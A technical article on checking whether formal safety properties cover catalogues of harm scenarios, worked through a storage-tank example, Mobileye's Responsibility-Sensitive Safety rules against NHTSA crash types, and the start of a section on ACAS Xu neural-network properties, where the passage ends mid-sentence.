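# Auditing Whether a Formal Safety Property Covers a Catalogue of Harm Scenarios

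## What it means for a property to cover a harm

A formal safety property ("property" for short) is a mathematical statement that certain states or sequences of events never occur in a system, for example that two trains never stand on the same stretch of track, or that a robot arm never moves while its cage door is open. Formal verification means proving that a system obeys such a statement. Engineers carry out the proof inside a world model, which is a mathematical description of the system and its surroundings. The proof also relies on assumptions, which are statements about the world that the engineers take as given. A system's specification is the full set of properties it has to satisfy.

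A proof of this kind holds for every case in the model, including those nobody would think to test. It does not rule out harms that the property fails to forbid. To find those, an auditor needs an explicit list of harm scenarios, called a catalogue, to check the property against. Each scenario in the catalogue is a row. A gap is a harmful scenario that can happen even when the property holds.

Bad specifications cause accidents. The booklet *Out of control* (2003), from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, analyses 34 incidents in which industrial control systems failed. Inadequate specification was the primary cause of 44% of them, about three times the 15% for design and implementation, according to FMLink's *HSE publication helps FMs keep control systems safe*. The sample is small, the analysis dates from 1995, and few of these systems can have had a formal specification.

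For a long time, the main obstacle to using formal methods was producing the proofs. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, noted that formal methods were uncommon even among engineers of medical devices and aircraft, and forecast that AI would make them mainstream. A few months later, Syme (2026), in *Lean Squad*, described AI agents that research a codebase, write specifications for it and prove theorems about it, with almost no human labour. On three existing codebases, they produced more than 1,200 machine-checked theorems. As proofs take less human labour, more of the remaining work lies in choosing what to prove. *Asking the Right Question* (2026) describes the part left to humans as checking that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. In safety work, they must also check whether that theorem covers the harms they want to prevent.

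### Safety and liveness

*Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) gives the standard definitions. It treats one run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, each reached from the previous one by a single step. (A program that stops repeats its final state forever.) A property is a set of permitted sequences, and it holds for a program when every sequence the program can produce is in the set.

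A safety property is a set of permitted sequences with one further feature: every sequence outside the set has a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue. Write σ for a sequence, σᵢ for its first *i* states and *P* for the property. Then *P* is a safety property when

σ ∉ *P* ⟹ there is an *i* such that, for every continuation β, σᵢβ ∉ *P*.

When a run violates a safety property, something bad has happened by some step *i*, and nothing later undoes it. Lamport (2019) gives a handier test in *Safety, Liveness, and Fairness*: in any such run, one can point to the place where the violation occurs.

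A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, for example that a program terminates or that every request gets an answer. Formally, every finite beginning α has some continuation β with αβ ∈ *P*. No finite record can refute a liveness property, because the good thing might still happen later. Alpern and Schneider proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property.

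This matters to an audit because a system that does nothing satisfies many safety properties. A controller that never lets liquid into a tank will never overfill it. If somebody chooses a deadline, a safety property can also cover most harms of neglect, such as a fire pump that never starts, which otherwise look like liveness failures and seem to have no place in a list of forbidden events. "The pump eventually starts" is a liveness property, but "the pump starts within 30 seconds of the alarm" is a safety property, because it has definitely been violated if the pump hasn't started when the 30 seconds are over.

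Writers on AI often use "safety" more loosely. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) defines it in a footnote as the most important specifications of correct behaviour, whatever their logical form.

### Verification and coverage

Verification means checking whether the system satisfies the property, while coverage is about whether the property excludes the harm. An auditor can assess coverage before anyone has built the system, because it depends only on the property, the assumptions and the scenario.

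To state coverage exactly, take sequences of states of the world, described in enough detail to tell a harmful sequence from a harmless one. For a given row, let *E* be the sequences that are instances of the scenario. Let *H* be the harmful sequences, *P* the sequences that the property permits, and *A* the sequences consistent with the assumptions. The row is covered when

*E* ∩ *H* ∩ *P* ∩ *A* = ∅.

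In words, the property covers the scenario when no sequence is at once an instance of the scenario, harmful, permitted by the property and consistent with the assumptions. The definition includes *H*, the set of harmful sequences, because some instances of a scenario do no damage, and a property need not forbid those. A single sequence in all four sets shows a gap. It is also the most useful result an auditor can report, since engineers can argue about a concrete example more easily than about a general doubt.

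Let *B* be the set of sequences that the system can produce. A verification proof establishes that *B* ∩ *A* ⊆ *P*. Suppose the row is covered and the proof is sound, but the system produces a harmful instance of the scenario while the assumptions hold. By the proof, that sequence lies in *P*, so it lies in all four sets. Because the row is covered, those sets have no member in common, so the sequence cannot exist. The argument requires coverage, a sound proof and true assumptions.

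Pamela Zave and Michael Jackson arrived at an equivalent condition from the study of software requirements. On her own page about the work, Zave dates the mature version to their 1997 paper "Four dark corners of requirements engineering". University of Waterloo's *Terminology* sets out their vocabulary. A requirement describes the environment as the customer would like it to be. Domain knowledge, or a domain assumption, describes the environment as it is with or without the machine. A specification is something that programmers can implement directly and that helps to bring the requirement about. The condition is that domain assumptions and specification together must entail the requirement:

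*A*, *S* ⊢ *R*.

Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (2023), in *A reference model for requirements engineering*, teach it to students as the Zave–Jackson Validation Formula.

The assumptions are needed because a machine has no direct access to most of what people care about. *What are requirements?* (Easterbrook, 2004) uses the example of a door lock. The requirement is that only authorised people enter the building. The computer can detect typed characters but not whether someone is authorised, so the specification is that a valid password unlocks the door. This specification entails the requirement only if authorised people remember their passwords and keep them secret. They may do so in an office, but in Easterbrook's care home for the elderly, residents share passwords because they cannot remember them. There, the same software still meets its specification, but the requirement fails.

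Coverage is this condition applied one row at a time. Let the requirement *R* be "no harmful instance of this scenario occurs", and let the property serve as the specification. Then *A* and *P* entail *R* exactly when the four sets have no common member. Textbook terminology differs slightly. Easterbrook counts the entailment as part of verification and reserves "validation" for checking whether the analysts found all the relevant requirements and domain facts.

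### Four kinds of gap, in one storage tank

In this invented example, a tank has an inlet valve, an outlet pump, one level sensor and a controller. The world model's four variables are the sensor reading, the true level, the valve position and whether the pump is on. The property is that *the measured level never exceeds 90%*. One assumption is that the reading is always within two percentage points of the true level. The catalogue's four rows are overflow, the pump running dry, a cracked wall and a stuck sensor.

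The property covers overflow from ordinary overfilling. If the reading never exceeds 90% and the error never exceeds two percentage points, the true level never exceeds 92%, which is below the 100% at which the tank spills.

The simplest kind of gap is a harm that the property permits, such as the pump running dry. When the tank is empty and the pump is on, the reading is 0%, which is under the limit, but the pump destroys its bearings. The model already contains the pump and the level, so the repair is to add the property that the pump is never on while the measured level is below 10%. Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar gap in IronFleet, a verified system that keeps copies of a service synchronized across several servers. Its specification did not require each client request to take effect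 exactly once, so a duplicated network packet could make a request take effect more than once without violating anything the developers had proved.

A cracked wall is worse, because the model has no variable for the condition of the wall or for liquid in the soil. Some cracks would still affect the existing variables, for example by lowering the level while the pump is off. But a row stands for every version of its scenario, including one in which inflow offsets the leak and the reading stays at 60% all week. A sound tank can produce the same values for all four variables, so no property written in those variables can forbid the leaking tank and permit the sound one. An auditor who searches for counterexamples only inside the model will find none and may mark the row as covered. To close the gap, engineers have to add a variable, probably with a leak detector to measure it, and redo every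 proof in the larger model.

Proposals to prove AI systems safe run into this problem on a larger scale. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the world model include all potential future effects relevant to the safety specification. A model can meet that condition and still omit a harm that the specification omits. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, objects that such a proof only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather see the effort go directly into asking what could go wrong. Coverage checking is a way to ask that question while keeping the proof.

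The stuck-sensor scenario violates the assumption that the reading is accurate. Suppose the sensor jams at 60% while the tank fills. The reading never exceeds 90%, so the property holds, but the tank overflows. The formal definition still counts this row as covered, because the assumption excludes every sequence in which the sensor jams badly enough to matter. An auditor should therefore check whether each scenario makes an assumption false and, if it does, treat that row as a gap. Engineers can weaken the assumption by fitting a second sensor and assuming only that at least one of the two works, though a single lightning strike may still disable both.

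Most of the flaws that Fonseca and colleagues found were of this kind. They spent more than eight months on three verified systems and found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Two were in specifications, three in verification tools, and eleven in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the proved part to the network and the disk. One system, Chapar, used an algorithm that assumes a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates by a method that can lose or duplicate packets. A duplicated packet could overwrite new data with old.

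A newer, similar case is lean-zip, a compression library. Its main theorem, described in *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026), is that compressing any data below a size limit and then decompressing it returns the original exactly. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million runs of the library on automatically generated input, with no memory errors in the library's own code. The runs did expose a way to make the program fail in an unverified part, and a buffer overflow in the runtime of Lean, the proof language, which the proofs assume is correct. The proofs also assume that Lean's proof checker is correct. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bug that led Lean to accept a bogus proof of the theorem only a few lines long. Lean's developers have since patched the bug.

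The remaining kind of gap is a scenario missing from the catalogue. If someone pumps out the tank while its air vent is blocked, the pressure inside drops and the walls can buckle inward. None of the four rows covers this scenario. The property happens to permit it, but it could exclude another omitted scenario by luck. The audit does not show which, because it checks only the scenarios in the catalogue. New rows have to come from accident records, people who work with tanks, or a systematic search, because reading the property more closely does not reveal missing scenarios.

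Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, proposed a partial remedy. They add a row, "other", for every scenario that nobody has thought of, and estimate its frequency from the evidence that nothing in it has happened yet (if it had, it would have a row of its own). With a flat prior over possible rates, twenty years without a surprise at a single tank give a 95% probability that surprises come less often than 0.15 times a year, or about once in seven years. A thousand similar tanks over the same period would lower the bound a thousandfold. Neither bound limits how bad a surprise would be, and a new design has no operating record from which to calculate one.

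### Why the share of rows covered is a poor score

The tank's property covers one row in four, or 25%, if the stuck sensor counts as a gap. Splitting "overflow" into six rows by cause, such as a delivery too large or a valve left open, raises the score to six in nine, or 67%, without changing how dangerous the tank is. Kaplan and Garrick point out that the entries in a scenario list are categories, so the number of entries depends on how the analyst divides the scenarios.

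One definition treats risk as a set of triplets, each containing a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. Multiplying likelihood by damage gives an expected loss for each row, as in TU Delft's *Definition of Risk*, and these losses can serve as weights. The figures below are also invented, and the frequencies assume there is no 90% limit.

| Row | Times per year | Damage each time | Expected loss per year | Covered? |
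|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overflow | 0.5 | $100,000 | $50,000 | Yes |
| Pump runs dry | 0.2 | $10,000 | $2,000 | No: the property permits it |
| Cracked wall | 0.001 | $20,000,000 | $20,000 | No: the model cannot express it |
| Stuck sensor | 0.02 | $400,000 | $8,000 | No: an assumption is false |

The property covers $50,000 of the $80,000 expected loss, or 62.5%. Splitting the overflow row no longer changes the result, because its frequency is divided among the new rows. The weights also help in deciding which gap to close. Closing either the pump gap or the wall gap would raise the plain count to 50%, but the weighted score would rise to 65% for the pump and 87.5% for the wall.

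Kaplan and Garrick would not rely on the weighted score alone. Multiplying frequency by severity gives a cracked wall once in a thousand years the same score as a $200 nuisance a hundred times a year, which they call misleading. They also suggest keeping different types of damage separate, and deaths and money have no common unit. An audit should therefore list the uncovered rows, worst first, with their frequencies and severities next to any percentage. The total should also include the "other" row. If that row has an expected loss of $20,000 a year and the property covers none of it, the tank's coverage falls from 62.5% to 50%.

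## A driving-safety rule checked against 37 types of crash

Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) is a set of mathematical rules for how a self-driving car should behave around other road users. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed it in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) while at Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving systems. They wanted a safety guarantee that engineers could prove before a car went on the road. They estimated that it would take about thirty billion miles to show by test driving alone that a car causes no more than one death per billion hours, and that those miles would have to be driven again after every change to the planning software.

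The rules formalise four pieces of common sense. A driver should keep far enough behind the car in front to stop if it brakes suddenly, leave other cars room when moving sideways, take right of way only when others give it, and drive carefully where something blocks the view. Mobileye's *Implementing the RSS Model on NHTSA Pre-Crash Scenarios* compares these rules with a US government catalogue of 37 crash types, in enough detail for an outsider to redo the comparison.

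### The safe following distance

Suppose one car follows another along a straight road and the front car brakes hard. The rear car needs a large enough gap to stop in time even if it was accelerating when the front car braked. RSS assumes the worst case within fixed limits on acceleration and braking. Let *v* be the rear car's speed, *u* the front car's speed and ρ the rear car's response time. Let *a* be the rear car's hardest acceleration during that time, *b* the gentlest braking it applies afterwards, and *c* the front car's hardest braking.

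During the response time the rear car covers up to *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ², and its speed rises to *v* + *a*ρ. A car braking steadily at rate *b* from speed *s* travels *s*²/2*b* before it stops, so the rear car needs a further (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b*. The front car travels *u*²/2*c* while it stops, which counts in the rear car's favour. The minimum gap is the difference:

*d* = *v*ρ + ½*a*ρ² + (*v* + *a*ρ)²/2*b* − *u*²/2*c*,

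or zero if that comes out negative. Take both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), a response time of 1 s, acceleration of 3 m/s², gentlest braking of 4 m/s² and hardest braking of 8 m/s². Then

*d* = 20 + 1.5 + 66.1 − 25 = 62.6 metres.

Much of this distance comes from the difference between the two braking rates. If the rear car were also guaranteed to brake at 8 m/s², 29.6 metres would be enough.

The formula compares only where the two cars stop. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues justify this by assuming that *b* is smaller than *c*. Once the two speeds match, the front car is slower from then on, so the gap keeps shrinking until both cars stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or at the end.

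Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019) showed in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* that this reasoning fails when the rear car has the better brakes. The rear car can hit the front one partway through the manoeuvre, even though its calculated stopping point is behind the front car's. If the two braking rates in the example are swapped, the formula gives a minimum gap of 4.6 metres, but the rear car closes 3.5 metres during its response time and another 6.1 before it slows to the front car's speed. A car following at 5 metres therefore satisfies the formula but crashes. Koopman and colleagues added a term for this case, which raises the minimum to 9.6 metres.

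### Dangerous situations and proper responses

RSS has a similar formula for the safe distance between cars side by side. A moment is *dangerous* for two cars when the distance along the road and the distance across it are both unsafe. Two cars close alongside each other in neighbouring lanes are not in a dangerous situation as long as both keep to their lanes. The *blame time* is the last moment before a dangerous stretch begins.

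A car's *proper response*, meaning what it must do next, depends on which of the two distances was still safe at the blame time. If it was the distance along the road, the rear car may accelerate by at most *a* during its response time and must then brake by at least *b* until it stops. The front car must brake no harder than *c*. If it was the distance across the road, both cars must stop moving sideways. A car going straight already satisfies this, so only a car that is drifting or cutting in has to act. When two cars meet head-on, both must brake, and the one on the wrong side of the road must brake harder.

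A car is responsible for a crash if it departed from the proper response at any time between the blame time and the impact. Two cars can share responsibility. The formal safety property is that *the car never departs from the proper response at a dangerous moment*. This is a safety property in the strict sense because every violation happens at an identifiable instant.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that a car which always obeys these constraints is never responsible for a crash, which nearly restates their definition of responsibility. More usefully, they show that the duties a car owes to several others at once never conflict, and that checking the present moment is enough, without simulating future traffic. The distance formulas provide the physical guarantee that two cars do not collide if both respond properly.

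### Traceability matrices

Requirements traceability means recording where each requirement on a system came from and what fulfils it. For a coverage audit, the record is a traceability matrix, a table linking each scenario in the catalogue to the properties meant to prevent it. Forward links run from a scenario to its properties, and backward links run from a property to the scenarios that justify it.

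Even before anyone examines the links, a matrix exposes two kinds of omission: orphan rows, which are scenarios with no property against them, and unjustified properties, which have no scenario behind them. An unjustified property may restrict the system for no reason, or the catalogue may lack a scenario that somebody once had in mind. For example, the 2017 RSS paper contains definitions for parking lots and other places without lanes, but Mobileye's comparison leaves such roads for a later article, so those definitions have no link back to a scenario.

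Each link needs a sufficiency argument, a written explanation of why no harmful version of the scenario can happen while the property holds and the assumptions are true. Without one, a mark in a cell shows only that someone thought the property was relevant to the scenario. Someone could then link the safe following distance to crashes caused by brake failure, because a longer gap helps a little, and the orphan row would disappear.

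For the crash type "lead vehicle stopped", the argument would use the distance formula to show that the cars do not touch if the automated car starts at a safe distance, detects the braking, responds within ρ and brakes by at least *b*, and the front car brakes by at most *c*. This relies on the automated car detecting the vehicle ahead. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that if the sensors miss that vehicle, RSS cannot guarantee even its first rule. The argument also covers the automated car only when it is the car behind.

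Current standards for road vehicles each require part of this work. ISO 26262, which covers failures of electrical and electronic systems, requires developers to trace each safety requirement up to its source and down to the design and the tests. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without any failure, and is relevant to the catalogue. According to Koopman and colleagues, it divides scenarios into known safe, known unsafe, unknown safe and unknown unsafe, and developers have to discover as many unsafe ones as they can with a given effort. UL 4600 requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is acceptably safe. Developers often draw it in Goal Structuring Notation, a type of diagram that links claims to evidence, according to *From Operational Design Domain to Action* (2026). IEEE 2846 addresses assumptions by defining a minimum set of reasonable assumptions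 and foreseeable scenarios for developers to consider (IEEE, 2022).

### Mobileye's comparison as a matrix

Najm, Smith and Yanagisawa compiled the catalogue for NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Pre-Crash Scenario Typology for Crash Avoidance Research* (2007). They used 2004 data on about 5.9 million police-reported crashes involving at least one light vehicle (a car, van, SUV or light pickup). For each type, they estimated the number of crashes, the economic cost and the functional years lost, which combine years of life lost to death and years of capacity lost to injury.

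Mobileye describes the catalogue as 37 scenarios that represent about 99.4% of light-vehicle crashes. Strictly, that figure belongs to 36 named types. The 37th is "other", the row that Kaplan and Garrick recommend adding to any list of scenarios, and here it has a measured size: 0.6% of crashes and about 0.75% of functional years lost. (All of these crashes come from ordinary traffic in 2004, so types peculiar to driverless cars would not show up.)

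Mobileye works through fourteen labelled scenarios: four with a vehicle ahead, three with cars moving sideways in the same direction, two with oncoming cars, four at junctions and one with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user. If the last scenario represents NHTSA's separate pedestrian and cyclist rows, the fourteen correspond to fifteen rows. Mobileye excludes vehicle failure, loss of control and crashes into stationary objects by name, which accounts for five more rows and leaves seventeen. The matrix below groups the 37 rows, with percentages summed from Najm and colleagues' figures.

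| NHTSA crash types | Rows | Share of crashes | Share of functional years lost | RSS rule linked to them | Mobileye's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lead vehicle stopped, slowing, slower or accelerating | 4 | 27.5% | 15.3% | Safe following distance | Rear car at fault |
| Changing lanes, turning or drifting, same direction | 3 | 11.1% | 5.6% | Safe distance when moving sideways | Usually the car that moved sideways |
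| Oncoming vehicles, with or without a manoeuvre | 2 | 2.3% | 8.6% | Safe distance, opposite directions | The encroaching car, or both |
| Red light, stop sign, and two types at junctions without signals | 4 | 12.7% | 16.3% | Right of way | Whichever car failed to respond properly |
| Pedestrian or cyclist, car going straight | 2 | 1.1% | 6.6% | Caution where the view is blocked | Pedestrian, if the car meets certain conditions |
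| Vehicle failure, loss of control, object struck | 5 | 12.8% | 20.7% | None | Excluded |
| Car runs off the road | 3 | 7.9% | 11.2% | None | No verdict |
| All others, including "other" | 14 | 24.7% | 15.7% | None | No verdict |

The fifteen rows with an argument account for about 55% of crashes and 52% of functional years lost. Some of Mobileye's labels match NHTSA's only loosely, so a generous reader could add the row for animals, which Mobileye counts among vulnerable road users, and a second row for turns at junctions without signals. That would bring the total to seventeen rows and 67% of crashes. Mobileye concludes that RSS "covers all the multi-agent scenarios" in the catalogue, but several of the rows without a verdict involve two cars, including left turns across oncoming traffic at signals (220,000 crashes) and reversing into another vehicle (131,000). The right-of-way rule may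 well handle the left turns, but an auditor has to leave that cell empty until someone writes the argument.

The five excluded rows make up 12.8% of crashes but 20.7% of functional years lost, because they include the most harmful crash type in the catalogue. That type, loss of control by a car that was simply driving along, accounts for 17.3% of functional years lost. Mobileye's wording also ends in "etc." If that includes running off the road, which also usually involves no other road user, the excluded share rises to 20.6% of crashes and 31.9% of functional years lost.

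Mobileye excluded these rows because RSS deals only with situations involving several road users. This is partly fair, since a car's specification can contain other properties, for brakes or for stability on ice, and those would get their own columns. But the excluded rows include about 96,000 crashes involving two or more vehicles, according to Najm and colleagues' breakdown by number of vehicles. They placed each crash in the first type that fitted, and vehicle failure and loss of control came early in the order, so a car that skids into another counts as a loss of control.

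### Covering blame and covering harm

For the rows it works through, Mobileye tries to show that whenever a driver's response counts as proper under RSS, a human judge would agree. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this soundness. They accept RSS verdicts that blame the automated car too readily, but none that clear it when a person would blame it. A row passes if the verdict is right, whether or not anyone is hurt.

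Mobileye's test replaces *H*, the set of harmful sequences in the formal definition of coverage, with a smaller set, the collisions that a person would blame on the automated car. A property that covers all the harm in a row also covers these collisions, but one that covers these collisions may leave other harm in the row uncovered.

"Lead vehicle stopped" is the most common type of crash in the catalogue, at 16% of the total. If an automated car is waiting at a red light and an inattentive driver hits it from behind, the automated car has followed every rule and the other driver is correctly held at fault under RSS, but people in both cars may still be hurt.

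The automated car can also hit the car in front. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe the limits *a* and *c* as bounds on reasonable behaviour, which need not be physical maxima, and a driver who exceeds them at a dangerous moment becomes responsible for the crash. Weast, in *An Open, Transparent, technology neutral Industry-driven Approach to Safety*, lists the hardest braking of six production cars, from 8.19 m/s² for a 1996 Honda Civic to 12.57 m/s² for a 2018 Porsche 911, all above the 8 m/s² used in the worked example. If the Porsche's driver brakes fully for a child, and the automated car is following at 62.6 metres and does the least that the rules require, it needs another 9 metres to stop and hits the Porsche at about 31 km/h. Under RSS with these limits, the Porsche's driver is to blame for braking harder than 8 m/s².

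RSS treats hidden pedestrians in a way that makes the difference plainest. A child running out at 10 km/h from behind a parked car may come into the camera's view when the automated car is only 0.3 metres short of the child's path. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues calculate that a car would have to drive slower than 1 m/s, less than walking pace, to be sure of stopping, even if it passes 5 metres to the side of the parked cars. They reject this as too defensive. Instead, in a residential street, the car is not responsible for hitting a hidden pedestrian if it meets two conditions:

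- It did not accelerate during its response time after the pedestrian came into view, and from then on it braked by at least *b*.
- Between that first view and the impact, its average speed was lower than the pedestrian's.

They also derive the constant speed at which a car can always meet both conditions. At a sideways distance *x* from the hiding place, it is any speed below

*b*(−ρ + √(ρ² + 2*x*/*b*)).

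With the earlier values for ρ and *b* and a distance of 5 metres, this is 3.5 m/s, or 12.5 km/h. Suppose the car is doing 3.4 m/s and is 3 metres short of the spot when a teenager sprints out at 20 km/h. The teenager covers the 5 metres in 0.9 seconds. The car is still within its response time, so it has not begun to brake and hits the teenager at 12 km/h. The car did not accelerate and was moving more slowly than the teenager, so it is not responsible and the property permits the collision.

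Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that the damage in such cases should not be severe, and the 12 km/h figure partly supports this. But the damage can be severe in their example of a pedestrian waiting at a red light beside a crossing. The car is allowed to assume that the pedestrian will stay on the pavement, so it may drive at normal urban speed. If the pedestrian steps out too late for the car to stop, the pedestrian may die, and the car is again not responsible. NHTSA's row for pedestrians struck by a car going straight accounts for 0.7% of crashes and 5.2% of functional years lost. This row passes Mobileye's test even though a test for harm finds a gap.

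The RSS paper gives a strong reply, which is that no car in traffic can guarantee zero collisions. A car in the middle lane of a motorway, with others in front, behind and on both sides, cannot prevent any of them from swerving into it. It could avoid this situation only by never leaving the parking lot. A property that no car can satisfy is useless, so RSS uses one that a car can satisfy by its own actions. The paper adds that if every road user followed RSS there would be no accidents, since every accident has at least one party to blame.

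This last argument makes coverage depend on a very strong assumption, that everyone else on the road behaves properly. Under that assumption, RSS covers nearly every row with two road users, but most of those crashes happen because somebody doesn't behave properly. As with the storage tank, a scenario that makes an assumption false counts as a gap.

The reply does justify using RSS as the property to prove, and an auditor can still compare that property with harm and list the harms it doesn't cover. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) shows that a proof can address harm directly. It models an RSS controller together with the physics of driving, proves that no collisions occur, and adds monitors that check during driving whether the proof's conditions still hold.

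Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, give a reason to keep both measures. Their separate criteria for an acceptably safe automated vehicle include not driving negligently, causing less harm overall than human drivers in comparable conditions, and not shifting risk onto vulnerable people. RSS mainly addresses the first. A fleet could satisfy RSS and still injure more pedestrians than human drivers do if people tend to slow down beside parked cars more than RSS requires.

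Some parts of RSS require a car to act even when the danger is not its fault. A car that another driver cuts off must brake moderately, and Weast's slides list a fifth rule, that a car must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. Each of these requirements forbids some harmful sequences that would otherwise be permitted, but neither helps when there is no time to react.

### Friction, slope and the choice of parameters

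Even where RSS is meant to prevent a collision, the guarantee depends on the values of ρ, *a*, *b* and *c*. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues leave these to regulators and note that they can differ for wet roads, ice and snow. Koopman and colleagues asked whether a car can determine the right values when it needs them. Intel, which owned Mobileye, funded their work and employed one of them, Weast.

Braking depends on the friction between each tyre and the patch of road beneath it, so an average for the road is not enough. The front car may brake on a cleared track through snow while the rear car, slightly to one side, has its wheels on ice. On a bend, the tyres use some of their grip to turn the car, which leaves less for braking. On a descent, gravity reduces the rate at which the cars can slow down. If the 4 and 8 m/s² in the worked example are what the tyres can deliver on level ground, a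 slope of one in ten reduces them to about 3 and 7 m/s² and increases the safe distance from 63 to 81 metres.

Choosing cautious values everywhere does not solve the problem. For two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h), Koopman and colleagues calculated safe distances from 1.4 metres to 727 metres. The shortest is for a rear car with excellent brakes behind one that can hardly slow down, and the longest is for a rear car on ice behind one with excellent grip. A car that always assumed the worst case would leave 727 metres in front of it even on a dry summer day, which nobody would accept. In some situations, no gap is safe. In one of their examples, the front car slides down an icy valley road and up the other side, then slides back and hits the car behind, even though that car had left a long gap.

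They propose dividing the conditions in which a car may drive into many small regions, such as "dry, flat, divided highway at 54 to 56 mph" or "steep hill with ice". Within each region the parameters have fixed bounds, so engineers can prove RSS for the worst case inside them. The car estimates which region it is in and switches as conditions change. They acknowledge that uncertainty remains, but it is now confined to one identifiable assumption, that the car has picked the right region. This helps an audit because a scenario such as "ice patch on an otherwise dry road" becomes a test of how the car picks its region and can have its own row.

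*VLM-CASE* (2026) still starts from this difficulty, observing that no single set of RSS parameters suits all conditions and that existing methods for adjusting them lack a source of knowledge about the surroundings while the car is driving.

### RSS and IEEE 2846 in 2025 and 2026

RSS remains in use. Mobileye names it as one of two key safety frameworks behind its robotaxi technology, and the German testing company TÜV SÜD certified Mobileye's safety approach in May 2026 for Level 4 vehicles, which drive themselves without human supervision under specified conditions, according to Mobileye's *AV Safety* page. Volkswagen's ID. Buzz robotaxi uses a driving policy based on RSS and was planned to start service in 2026 with Uber in Los Angeles and Lyft in Dallas, according to Mobility Engineering Tech's *MOIA’s L4 ID. Buzz AVs Starting Service Next Year*. Researchers also use the RSS formulas,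 though *ScenePilot* (2026), a method for generating critical test scenarios, calls RSS widely adopted but finds its distances too conservative for that purpose and replaces them with the physical limits of braking.

Mobileye is now more explicit about blame and harm. Its account of driving policy again uses the example of a street lined with parked cars, now with a child on a fast electric bicycle. Mobileye argues that the safest car would crawl but block traffic, and that society balances safety against efficiency by deciding what risk is reasonable. On this view, the hidden-pedestrian gap is a deliberate choice. A matrix should record it as an accepted risk and name whoever accepted it, because a regulator would have no reason to question a row marked "covered". Mobileye also invites outsiders to identify any scenario that a car operating under RSS could not handle.

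IEEE 2846 is still an active standard. IEEE (2026) announced an amendment, 2846a, that adds scenarios and road users, with the formal reissue due in the summer of 2026. A companion document from April 2025, IEEE 3321, helps developers apply the assumptions about other road users. A developer with an existing matrix must add a row with its own sufficiency argument for each new scenario, and may need to change parameter values in existing rows to account for new road users.

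## An aircraft collision-avoidance network that met its properties and still allowed collisions

The RSS rules apply to a whole manoeuvre, from the moment a situation becomes dangerous until the cars stop. Researchers who verify neural networks often prove something much narrower, such as that the network's output lies in a given set for a given range of inputs. One of their most popular test cases is a group of networks developed for ACAS Xu, a system that tells unmanned aircraft which way to turn to avoid other aircraft.

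ACAS Xu normally works from large tables that its designers compute in advance. For each situation, a table lists the expected cost of every possible instruction, and the system issues the cheapest. The tables take up more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware, so researchers trained neural networks to imitate them in less than 3 megabytes. These networks are a research prototype based on an early version of the tables. According to Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, the system in operation relies on certified tables. They compared five of the networks with the tables. The two agreed in 92% to 99% of the situations where the table calls for no manoeuvre, but in only 57% to 70% of those where it calls for one. (Some of the mismatch may come from later changes to the tables.)

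### Forty-five networks and ten properties

The system has seven inputs: the distance to the other aircraft (the intruder), its direction, its heading relative to the drone's, the speeds of both aircraft, the time until they lose vertical separation, and the previous advisory. Once a second it issues one of five advisories: clear of conflict (no manoeuvre), a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second), or a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The designers trained 45 networks, one for each combination of nine values of the time to loss of vertical separation and five previous advisories. Each network takes the other five inputs and scores every advisory, and the system issues the one with the lowest score.

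Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, introduced a tool for proving statements about such networks and tried it on ten properties.

| Property | In plain words | Networks checked | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a fixed limit | All 45 | Proved for 41, timed out on 4 |
| 2 | In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 (all with a previous turn advisory) | Proved for 1, false for 35 |
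| 3 | If the intruder is close, straight ahead and approaching, the advisory is not "clear of conflict" | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| 4 | The same, if the intruder is flying away more slowly than the drone | 42 | Proved for all 42 |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 (clear of conflict, 0 s) | Proved |
| 6 | If the intruder is far enough away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 (clear of conflict, 0 s) | Proved |
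| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 (clear of conflict, 100 s) | Timed out |
| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is that or "clear of conflict" | 1 (weak left, 100 s) | False |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is "strong left" even after "weak right" | 1 (weak right, 5 s) | Proved |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is "clear of conflict" | 1 (strong left, 20 s) | Proved |

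The brackets give the previous advisory and the vertical time for which the designers trained the network. The 42 networks exclude the three for a previous "clear of conflict" and a vertical time of 60 seconds or more. The 171 checks produced 130 proofs, 36 counterexamples and 5 timeouts. Katz and colleagues report that the failures of property 2 were acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their last advisory. The failure of property 8 exposed a discrepancy between the network and the table, which retraining was meant to fix.

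### One output and a minute of flight

All ten are open-loop properties, which means that they constrain a single run of the network. If *N* is the network, *X* a set of inputs and *Y* a set of acceptable outputs, an open-loop property has the form

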